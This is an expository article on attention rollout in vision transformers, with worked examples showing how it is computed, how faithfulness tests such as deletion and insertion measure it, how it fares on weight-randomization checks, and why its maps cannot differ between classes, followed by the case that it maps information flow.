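# Class specificity and weight randomization tests for vision transformer attention maps

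## How a vision transformer classifies an image and how attention rollout maps it

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing the patches as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model processes words. The tokens exchange information through attention, in which each token takes a weighted average over the whole sequence. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of all layers together and displays the result as a heatmap over the image. People often present this heatmap as an explanation of the classification.

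Two checks test this reading. The class specificity check compares maps for two different classes on the same image to see whether they differ. The randomization test, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced, replaces some or all of the trained weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. Interpreting a pass or a failure requires knowing what goes into the map, and therefore how the network works.

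### From patches to logits

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. The network divides an image into patches. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of fixed length (also 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original models). The network then puts one extra vector, the class token [CLS], at the front of the sequence. The token's initial value is learned and is the same for every image. Finally, the network adds a learned position embedding to every vector to encode each patch's place in the grid. The first layer therefore receives 197 tokens.

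Each layer begins with attention. It normalizes every token's vector and multiplies it by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key, divided by the square root of their length *d*, is a score for how strongly *i* draws on *j*. A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

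Row *i* of the matrix *A* holds the weights that token *i* gives to every token, including itself. The output for token *i* is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by that row, and the product *AV* gives the outputs for the whole sequence. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each token's value vector contributes to each output. Every layer of ViT-Base has twelve attention "heads" that perform this operation in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, and another learned matrix combines the heads' outputs.

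The layer then adds the attention output to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network with a nonlinearity between the layers, processes each token separately. A second residual connection adds the MLP's output to the token's vector.

After the last layer (the twelfth in ViT-Base), the classifier head takes only the class token's final vector as input. In a fine-tuned ViT, the head is a single linear layer with one row of weights per class. It outputs one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Tokens mix only through attention, so a patch can affect the prediction only through what attention carries from it to the class token, directly or through other patches, which is the best reason for looking at attention weights.

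### The rollout product

The attention matrix of one layer does not tell us which patches the class token has drawn on. By the later layers every token is already a blend of many patches, so a large weight on the token at some position need not mean a large contribution from the pixels there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout as a remedy, for text models. They average the attention matrices of a layer over its heads and then account for the residual connection. If *V* holds the token vectors that enter the layer, attention plus residual gives *V* + *AV*, which equals (*A* + *I*)*V*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that each row again sums to one yields a matrix that is half attention and half identity, and rollout is the product of these matrices with the last layer on the left:

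$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

Abnar and Zuidema interpret the matrix product as a sum over paths. They treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes along one link between neighbouring layers. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share of information that travels by that path, and adding up the shares for all paths gives the total. In ViT-Base, the product sums over 197¹¹ paths from the class token at the top to any one patch at the bottom.

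The map is the class token's row of *R*, without the class token's own entry. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) gives the usual last steps: arranging the 196 scores in the 14 by 14 grid, enlarging the grid to 224 by 224 by interpolation, and rescaling the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

An example with two layers and three tokens shows the arithmetic. The tokens are CLS, a patch with a dog and a patch with a cat. The table gives the attention rows of layer 1, in that order, before and after mixing with the identity matrix.

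| Token | Attention row, layer 1 | Half attention, half identity |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Dog patch | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Cat patch | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 |

In layer 2 only the class token's row matters, because the map reads no other. That row is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and mixing turns it into (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The rollout score of the dog patch is then

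$$0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.285$$

The first term represents information that moved from the dog patch to the class token in layer 1 and stayed there. The second represents information that stayed at the dog patch until layer 2, and the third represents information that reached the class token through the cat patch. The same sum gives 0.435 for the class token and 0.280 for the cat patch, so the full row is (0.435, 0.285, 0.280).

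Layer 2 alone gives the cat patch twice the weight of the dog patch, but rollout gives the dog patch 0.005 more weight than the cat patch. Because there are only two patches, the final rescaling sets the dog patch to 1 and the cat patch to 0, so the heatmap shows a bright dog beside a dark cat despite the small margin.

Some papers omit the halves from the rollout formula. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, define rollout as a product of matrices *I* + *A*. They number the layers from the output backwards, so the order of multiplication is the same. *GMAR* (2025) also omits the halves, while *DEX-AR* (2026) adds the identity and then divides each row by its sum.

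Halving *I* + *A* does not change the final map in plain rollout. Every row of *A* sums to one, so every row of *I* + *A* sums to two, and leaving out the halving doubles the result at each layer. In the example, this gives (1.74, 1.14, 1.12), four times the earlier row. In a twelve-layer model the factor is 4,096, but rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 removes it. Normalization matters when a method alters the attention weights before multiplying the matrices. Chefer and colleagues' method replaces each attention weight with the positive part of the product of its gradient and a relevance score. The rows then have different sums, so dividing each by its own sum would change how much each intermediate token counts.

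Because their rows sum to one, the matrices multiplied in rollout are also the kind that describe Markov chains. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses this property to track how rollout changes with depth, measured by the Dobrushin coefficient. This coefficient is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of a matrix. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no overlap. For the mixed layer 1 matrix above it is 0.8, from the dog and cat rows. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, so further layers can bring the rows closer together but cannot push them apart. The paper measures this contraction in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. It does not study images, but the mathematics is the same. If the coefficient gets close to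 zero in a ViT, the class token's row is nearly the same as any patch's row, and the map has little to do with the class token in particular.

Rollout also requires an attention matrix that links a class token to all patches at once. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) could apply it to only one of the seven transformer variants in their benchmark, the original ViT design, because the other six have no such matrix.

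### What the product leaves out

Rollout uses only the model's attention weights. It leaves out the value vectors and the matrix that combines the heads, so a token that receives a large weight but passes on a vector close to zero still gets full credit. It also leaves out the MLPs and normalization steps, although they change every token's vector between one attention step and the next. The equal split between attention and identity is an assumption that follows from the rescaling. Rollout does not measure how large the attention output is relative to the vector it is added to.

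Averaging over heads also hides the differences between them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers, some heads spread their attention over most of the image while others attend to nearby patches.

Rollout doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers a class's logit, because a softmax produces only positive weights. In layer 2 of the example, ignoring the MLP and normalization, suppose that the dog patch's value vector, after passing through the head, adds 3 to the "dog" logit per unit of attention, and the cat patch's subtracts 1. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the patches contribute +0.6 and −0.4. The mixed attention row contains 0.1 and 0.2 for these patches, so the patch that lowers the "dog" logit gets the larger positive number. Chefer and colleagues identify this as a defect of rollout, since contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score.

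Finally, rollout omits the classifier head. Swapping the head's "dog" and "cat" rows swaps the two logits but leaves the rollout row at (0.435, 0.285, 0.280). As Chefer and colleagues note, rollout produces the same map for a given image regardless of the target class, which is the class whose score the map is supposed to explain. The rollout function in PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, accepts a target class as an argument but ignores it. PyHealth's documentation still recommends the method for "understanding which medical codes drove a particular prediction", which is a question about a class.

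Abnar and Zuidema offered some early evidence in 2020 of how much these omissions distort the map. They trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, blanked out the input words one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores at the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. When they compared the scores with the gradient of the output with respect to the input instead, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.54. On a larger pretrained model for movie-review sentiment, however, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout improved on raw attention in each case, but in the pretrained model it was still nearly unrelated to the gradients. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method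 makes many simplifying assumptions. Biccari and colleagues went further in 2026, writing that the missing components mean rollout scores are neither causal effects nor faithful attributions of the whole model.

### Faithfulness, and how deletion and insertion measure it

Faithfulness is how closely a map's scores match the influence of image regions on the model's output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, require a faithful map to pick out every region that substantially affects the output and no other region.

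*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which it defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. An explanation of an image classifier can easily have one property without the other. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a faithful map highlights the road. That map looks wrong to a person and loses points in a localization test, which compares it with a human-drawn outline of the car. An unfaithful map that traces the car would look fine.

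Dosovitskiy and colleagues made rollout maps with the ViT-L/16 model, published a selection, and concluded that the model attends to regions relevant to the class. Such pictures show that the bright regions are the ones a person would have chosen, but not whether changing those regions would change the model's output.

Poolpol and colleagues found the same gap in a ViT that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. In their example of a malignant scan, two gradient-weighted attention methods, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM, both highlighted the lesion. But their scores on a deletion test over the whole test set differed substantially, at 0.336 and 0.412 (lower is better).

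No one can observe the true influence of every region, so all measures of faithfulness are proxies that rest on assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out for text models. For images, the most common proxies are the deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels or patches, starting with those the map scores highest. After each step, the model classifies the image again and the tester records the probability of the class. If the map ranks the regions well, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly and the area large.

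Suppose the target class for the earlier dog and cat image is "cat", with a probability of 0.60 on the intact image, 0.70 without the dog patch, 0.15 without the cat patch and 0.10 without either. Rollout ranks the dog patch first, so deletion gives the sequence 0.60, 0.70, 0.10, with an area under the curve of 0.525. The opposite ranking gives 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and an area of 0.25. A lower deletion area is better, so rollout has the worse order for this class. Rollout also does worse on insertion, where a higher area is better, with 0.25 against 0.525 for the opposite ranking. Measuring "dog" instead could well reverse these results, so a deletion score means little without knowing which class was measured.

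Chefer and colleagues record accuracy over many images instead of the probability of a class. They also run the removal from the lowest score up, in which case a good map should leave accuracy intact for a long time. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) combines both directions in one number. It removes the 196 patches of a ViT one by one and subtracts the area for "most important first" from the area for "least important first". For rollout on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the result is 0.474 − 0.205, or about 0.27.

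A harder problem is what to put where the removed patch was. Black or grey squares are themselves visual evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval region restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they chose constant values, because a good classifier can infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking depends heavily on the fill, for a ViT as well as a convolutional network. They also proved that this instability arises even in a linear model, where replacing the removed features with zeros makes one group of methods optimal and adding uniform noise to them makes a different group optimal. Insertion rankings were steadier,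 but for a poor reason: about 80 percent of the insertion score comes from images so unlike the training data that the model's response to them is hard to interpret.

ViTs allow a cleaner removal, because the tester can block a patch inside the attention computation so that no other token can use it. This made a large difference in tests by Poolpol and colleagues. With black fill, the deletion area was nearly the same for Gradient Attention Rollout (0.346) as for a random order of patches (0.355). With attention masking, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares probably disrupt the model wherever they fall, which hides whatever the map got right.

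The fill can even change which method scores best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers of silicon wafer defects. With zeros as the fill, rollout on a small ViT had a deletion area of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for three other networks paired with Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score. With a blurred fill, the order of the model families reversed. Jia and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of model, explanation method and way of removing patches. A deletion score for rollout is hard to use without knowing all three.

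## The case that an explanation must change with the class and the weights

The score that a classifier gives a class depends on the image, the trained weights and the class itself. On this view, a heatmap offered as the reason for that score should depend on all three. A map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights explains an untrained network as well as the trained one, and a map that stays the same for another class explains that class's score equally well. This is a weak requirement, since it covers only whether the map changes and not what a correct map looks like.

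### Replacing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on a model's weights. Vision transformers did not exist yet, so they used convolutional networks and a multilayer perceptron. In cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the classifier head with random numbers, then randomized each layer below it in turn until no trained weights remained, making a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In layer-by-layer randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find which layers a map depends on.

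They also retrained networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing with the labels shuffled. These networks memorized the training set, with accuracy above 95 percent, but did no better than guessing on new images, so they had learned nothing about how what an image shows relates to its correct label. If their maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing that relationship.

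Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which check whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. One uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values, so flipping the sign of every score changes only the first. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. As a baseline, they compared gradient maps with random noise on 50 ImageNet images, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

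Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the upper layers were randomized. Guided Backprop failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, detailed maps, and these stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map pixel by pixel, also failed. In one example, the team applied Guided Backprop to an X-ray from a challenge to estimate children's bone age, once with a trained network and once with entirely random weights, and could not see a difference between the two maps. They concluded that methods with this defect are unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining what it has learned.

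Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later narrowed the result in *When Explanations Lie*. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example, in which every layer was random. But Sixt and colleagues' own Guided Backprop maps still did not change when they randomized the last layer, so the method still fails the test for the upper layers. They found the same failure in six other methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not reported as failing, and they consider it disqualifying because the last layer is responsible for the prediction.

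The test remains in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies cascading randomization to a new explanation method but leaves out SSIM, because of evidence that the index can stay high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the same logic to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights received interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for fully trained ones, so a high score alone does not show that training produced the features. The test also has critics. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original results.

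### Why an outline of the object is persuasive

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or any training. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its output looks strikingly like some of the maps that had failed their tests. Applied to a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird. A viewer who knows that the right answer is "bird" can easily take such an outline as evidence that the network recognized the bird by its shape, even though an edge detector would produce the same outline without a network. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias and conclude that looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it reflects what the network used or only the edges in the image.

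A very small network shows how an untrained model can produce edges. Suppose that it slides a single 3 by 3 filter *w* over a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get its output *l*. Let *a* be 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient for the pixel at row *i* and column *j* is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

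In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of *a* are equal, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine filter weights or zero, and it does not vary from pixel to pixel. Next to an edge, some values of *a* are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient is a partial sum and stands out from its surroundings. The edges therefore appear in the gradient even when the filter weights are random.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the image appears more directly in the explanation. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. In an image of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the image remained recognizable in both products.

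Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, connected this problem to the class check. They gave a digit classifier a picture of a 3 and made a gradient-times-input map for each of several labels. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, including those for "5" and "7". Image features that are incidental to the decision, such as sharp edges, thus get high scores for many labels. They can also keep those scores when the weights are randomized, so the same flaw can make a method fail both checks.

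Their remedy compares each pixel's scores across labels. A positive score stays in a label's map only if no other label gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. With random weights, each of *k* labels is equally likely to have the score that is kept, so a pixel stays in the map with probability 1/*k*, or one in a thousand for ImageNet. In their test on VGG-19, a convolutional network, the map went almost blank when they reinitialized any layer. In a trained network, the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as high as the others, and much of the map remains.

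However, the competition would empty almost any map made from random scores, so passing the test in this way is weak evidence that the trained network's map is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. Random noise generated afresh for each set of weights and each class would pass both checks but explain nothing. The checks can therefore show that a map is missing something, but not that it is right.

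### One image, one rollout map

Designers of explanation methods have long treated sensitivity to the class as a basic requirement. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) asked that a good visual explanation be class-discriminative, meaning that it should locate the target category in the image. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they showed that the Guided Backprop maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were very similar, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for one and the dog for the other. Their requirement is stricter than the argument here needs. A classifier may rely on the background instead of the animal, so the map only has to differ where the evidence for the two classes differs.

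For rollout, no experiment is necessary. Write *R*(*x*, *c*) for the rollout matrix that someone computes for image *x* in order to explain class *c*. Then

$$R(x,c) = \hat{A}_L(x)\cdots\hat{A}_1(x)$$

$$\text{so}\quad R(x,c) - R(x,c') = 0 \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all classes } c \text{ and } c'$$

*c* does not appear on the right-hand side of the first line. The model computes the attention matrices in the factors before the head computes any logit, and the identity matrix is constant. The result holds for every image and every set of weights, trained or not. It would fail only in a network that receives the class as part of its input, which a standard ViT does not.

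The example with a class token, a dog patch and a cat patch shows what gets lost. With attention weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the dog patch contributed +0.6 to the "dog" logit and the cat patch −0.4. Suppose the head also has a row for "cat", where each unit of attention to the dog patch subtracts 2 from the "cat" logit and each unit to the cat patch adds 2. With the MLP and normalization left out as before, the contributions are as follows.

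| Patch | Contribution to "dog" logit | Contribution to "cat" logit | Rollout score for "dog" | Rollout score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Cat patch | −0.4 | +0.8 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

The dog patch raises the "dog" logit and lowers the "cat" logit, and the cat patch does the reverse. An explanation of "dog" should therefore favour the dog patch, and an explanation of "cat" the cat patch. Rollout gives the same heatmap for both classes, with the dog patch slightly ahead. This ranking is correct for "dog" only by luck, since rollout does not use the classification head.

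Chefer and colleagues made the argument for real transformers in 2020. They took images containing two objects from different classes and used each method to produce a map for each class. Rollout and raw attention gave the same map for both classes because neither method takes the class into account. The layer-wise relevance methods they tested also produced similar maps for the two classes. Grad-CAM's maps did differ, but Chefer and colleagues did not find them convincing. Their own method produced two distinct maps, each highlighting the object of the chosen class.

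Their method can do this because it multiplies relevance scores by gradients, and both depend on the target class. The relevance starts from a vector with a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere, and the gradients are those of that class's logit. The two-object pictures are too few to show how often the new method separates classes. The number of examples does not matter for rollout, because the proof covers every image.

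Later work, including work that uses rollout, agrees that the method is class-agnostic. Jia and colleagues, who chose rollout because it stays close to the forward pass, note that it estimates how much each token contributes to the class token regardless of which logit is highest. *There is More to Attention* (2025) builds a filtered variant of rollout and describes both methods as class-agnostic because they use nothing from the output layer. To get a class-specific version, it multiplies the attention weights by gradients of the target class before combining them. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) also contrasts rollout's class-agnostic maps with the class-specific ones of Chefer and colleagues. It partly blames rollout for ignoring skip (residual) connections, which is a mistake because the identity matrix in the formula is there to represent them. Even a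 perfect account of those connections would not make the product depend on the class.

### Failure by construction and failure in practice

Rollout fails the class check by construction because its formula does not include the class. Some other methods include the class in their formula but still return almost the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues make this distinction, describing rollout and raw attention as class-agnostic by definition and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as practically class-agnostic. Their perturbation scores for LRP also barely depended on which class they used to make the map.

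LRP starts with the score of the target class and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the inputs that contributed to it. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) tested it on three convolutional networks. For each image they made one map for each of the top three predictions and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16, using a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. They scaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" to the range from 0 to 1 and found a difference of 0.000371 in total absolute value.

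Sixt and colleagues also explained why a map can stop depending on the class even when the method starts from that class. A method that counts only positive contributions multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Multiplying that matrix by any starting vector gives the same pattern, so the class affects only the pattern's overall size, and rescaling the map removes that difference.

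Two image regions and two classes are enough to see this happen. Let every layer use the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the relevance start as (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat". After one layer the two vectors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), which are still easy to tell apart. After three layers they are (0.752, 0.248) and (0.744, 0.256), and after five they agree to three decimal places, at about (0.750, 0.250). The region listed first gets three quarters of the relevance for either class.

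Gu and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that the same neurons are active whatever the target class, so relevance can only reach the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues reject this, and their results favour their own account. A version of LRP that keeps negative contributions also depends on which neurons are active, but its relevance vectors did not converge. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and its vectors converged only when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction.

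The evidence on gradient methods is less clear. Chefer and colleagues observed that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods gave similar outputs for different classes, and called them all class-agnostic in practice. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class with maps for a randomly chosen one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods but between 0.4 and 0.8 for the non-converging ones, which include gradients. "Class-agnostic in practice" can therefore mean anything from a strong resemblance to near identity, and whether a method counts as class-agnostic depends on the measure and the cutoff. Some resemblance may also be correct. If two dog breeds differ mainly in the face, a faithful map for either breed would concentrate on the face.

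A method's failure to distinguish classes can also go unnoticed for years. Sixt and colleagues point out that the standard image collections mostly show one class of object per picture, so nobody sees what happens when two classes compete. A method with this defect can even score better in a test against human judgment. In Chefer and colleagues' experiment on movie reviews, one variant of LRP highlighted positive and negative words together. This helped its score because the annotators had marked whole sentences, which often contain both.

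The difference between the two failures matters most when trying to repair them. Gu and colleagues made LRP class-specific by subtracting a map for the other classes from the map for the target class, which cancels the large shared part and leaves what belongs to the target. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not fix the underlying convergence, but the LRP maps for different classes do at least differ slightly. Subtracting one class's rollout map from another's leaves exactly zero at every patch. Because the rollout product never contained a class signal, no contrast or rescaling can recover one, and any repair has to add class-dependent information, such as a gradient.

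The same distinction applies to the weights. An edge detector is independent of all of them by construction, and rollout is independent of some. Rollout does not depend on the head or on the last layer's value matrix, output matrix and MLP, because none of these affects any attention matrix. Cascading randomization starts with the head, and this first step cannot change a rollout map, although it makes the predictions meaningless. Rollout does depend on the query and key weights of every layer, and on all the weights in earlier layers that affect the tokens. How much the map changes when those are randomized has to be measured, because the proof about classes does not determine it.

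### "Why this class and not that one"

Rollout therefore cannot answer "why this class and not that one". A classifier prefers "dog" to "cat" when the "dog" logit is higher, so the answer depends on the difference between the two logits. In the example, the dog patch contributes 0.6 to the "dog" logit and −0.4 to the "cat" logit, which favours "dog" by 1.0. The cat patch contributes −0.4 and 0.8, which favours "cat" by 1.2. Together, the two patches favour "cat" by 0.2.

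Asking "why cat and not dog" reverses both signs, giving −1.0 and +1.2. Swapping the two classes must therefore flip the sign of every value in a map of such differences. Swapping them leaves a rollout map unchanged, so it could be such a map only if it were zero everywhere. Because rollout scores are positive, a rollout map cannot show what separates the two classes.

A rollout map may still give a reasonable picture of where the class token's information came from. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses rollout on bird photographs for this purpose, on the grounds that a class-agnostic map is still informative about spatial focus when each image contains one labelled object. It adds a gradient-weighted method to study the predicted class. A rollout map that highlights the bird may well be accurate about location, but it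 gives no indication of why the model chose one species over another.

Rudin (2018) makes the class argument most forcefully in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The example is a picture of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin argues that knowing where a network looks does not tell the user what it does with that part of the image, and criticizes the habit of publishing only the map for the correct class. A reader who sees the husky highlighted next to the word "husky" gains confidence in both the map and the model, although the map for "flute" would have looked just as good. Rudin warns that the maps could be identical for all classes even if the model is always wrong.

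## The case that rollout maps information flow and need not name a class

Rollout maps cannot show what separates one class from another, but they may still show where in the image the class token's information came from. Defenders of the method say it was designed to show this, and a map of information flow need not change with the class. PyHealth's documentation describes rollout as a measure of how attention propagates information across layers, independent of any target class. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, which trains a ViT to attend more like people do, uses rollout because methods that treat each layer separately may misrepresent the cumulative flow of information to the class token.

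### What Abnar and Zuidema set out to estimate

Abnar and Zuidema wanted attention weights that refer to the original words, because the raw weights in their text model were almost uniform above the third layer. They offered the result as a diagnostic tool for visualization and debugging, and wrote that equating attention with explanation is wrong. They did not test images or ask whether the scores should differ between classes. However, they did not limit their claims to information flow. They wrote that the scores approximate how words contribute to a prediction better than raw attention does, and they used one map to explain a model's mistake.

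Their paper also introduced attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that can pass between a word and the class token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the earlier example, the three routes from the dog patch carry at most 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, a total of 0.45, and those from the cat patch carry at most 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, a total of 0.40. Rollout gave 0.285 and 0.280, a much narrower lead from the same weights, so the term "information flow" is ambiguous unless it comes with a definition of what is flowing.

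Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and attention flow on 2,000 sentences from the singular-or-plural verb task. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural. The two methods correlated about equally with the effect of blanking out words (0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow). Flow correlated better with input gradients (0.61 against 0.54), and Abnar and Zuidema considered it more reliable. Raw attention from the last layer did far worse than rollout, but raw attention from the first layer did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.69 for blanking out and 0.53 for gradients. Rollout's improvement over last-layer attention is therefore weak evidence that multiplying attention across layers is necessary.

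Chefer and colleagues objected that this evaluation included no benchmark with relevance labels from outside the network, and no rival method except raw attention. Another problem is that blanking out words and taking gradients both measure effects on the output rather than information flow. In one sentence that the model classified correctly, rollout gave high scores both to the subject, "article", and to "systems", a plural noun that suggests the wrong answer. The score for "systems" is misleading as an explanation of the prediction, but it may be right as an estimate of flow, because the model could have taken in information from both words and then discounted one. The same defence would work for any highlighted word, so the claim that rollout measures flow needs a separate test.

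### Gathering information and weighing it

The argument for ViTs rests on the order of computation. The network finishes the class token's final vector *z* before the head scores any class, which is why rollout gives every class the same map. The head then multiplies *z* by a row of weights *w* for each class *c* and adds a constant *b*. Suppose, as a simplification, that *z* is a sum of vectors *u*, one from each patch *j*. Then

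$$\text{logit}_c = b_c + \sum_j w_c \cdot u_j$$

The amount a patch supplied depends on the size of its vector *u*, which is the same for every class. Its effect on a class's score depends on the product of *u* and that class's weights, so it can be positive for one class and negative for another.

In the dog and cat example, let *z* have just two components, which the head uses as the "dog" and "cat" logits. The dog patch supplies (0.6, −0.4) and the cat patch supplies (−0.4, 0.8). These vectors have lengths of about 0.72 and 0.89, so the cat patch supplies somewhat more, regardless of the class in question. A map of these lengths would be class-agnostic and would correctly show how much each patch supplied.

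Some tasks call for a map that does not depend on a particular class. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), a device saves bandwidth by sending a server only some of an image's patches to classify, so it needs to find the patches that matter before the class is known. Standard rollout, which multiplies attention across all layers, gave lower accuracy than last-layer attention unless the device sent only a small fraction of the patches. A variant that uses only a selected range of layers, leaving out the noisy early ones, beat both. It also matched or exceeded gradient-weighted attention over most of the relevant range of fractions sent, which shows that a class-agnostic map can do this job.

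The same holds for questions about a whole encoder. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* compared bird classifiers whose encoders were pretrained on captions or on class labels. Rollout and a gradient-weighted method both led to the conclusion that the caption-trained encoder relied less on the background.

Anyone who defends rollout this way gives up the claim that its map shows why the model chose a class. A heatmap beside the word "dog" would need a caption describing it as a map of where the model gathered information, without implying that the bright regions supported that classification.

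### Vision transformers without classes

Self-supervised ViTs are the clearest case for a class-agnostic map, because they learn without labels and have no classes. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a training method in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of an image. The class token corresponds to no class despite its name, but its attention in the last layer still outlined objects.

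*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, reports that masks made from DINO's attention had a Jaccard similarity of 45.9 percent with the true objects (the area of overlap divided by the combined area), against 27.3 percent for a ViT trained with labels. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found that DINO's successor, DINOv2, also segments objects better than DeiT III, which learns from labels, and CLIP, which learns from captions.

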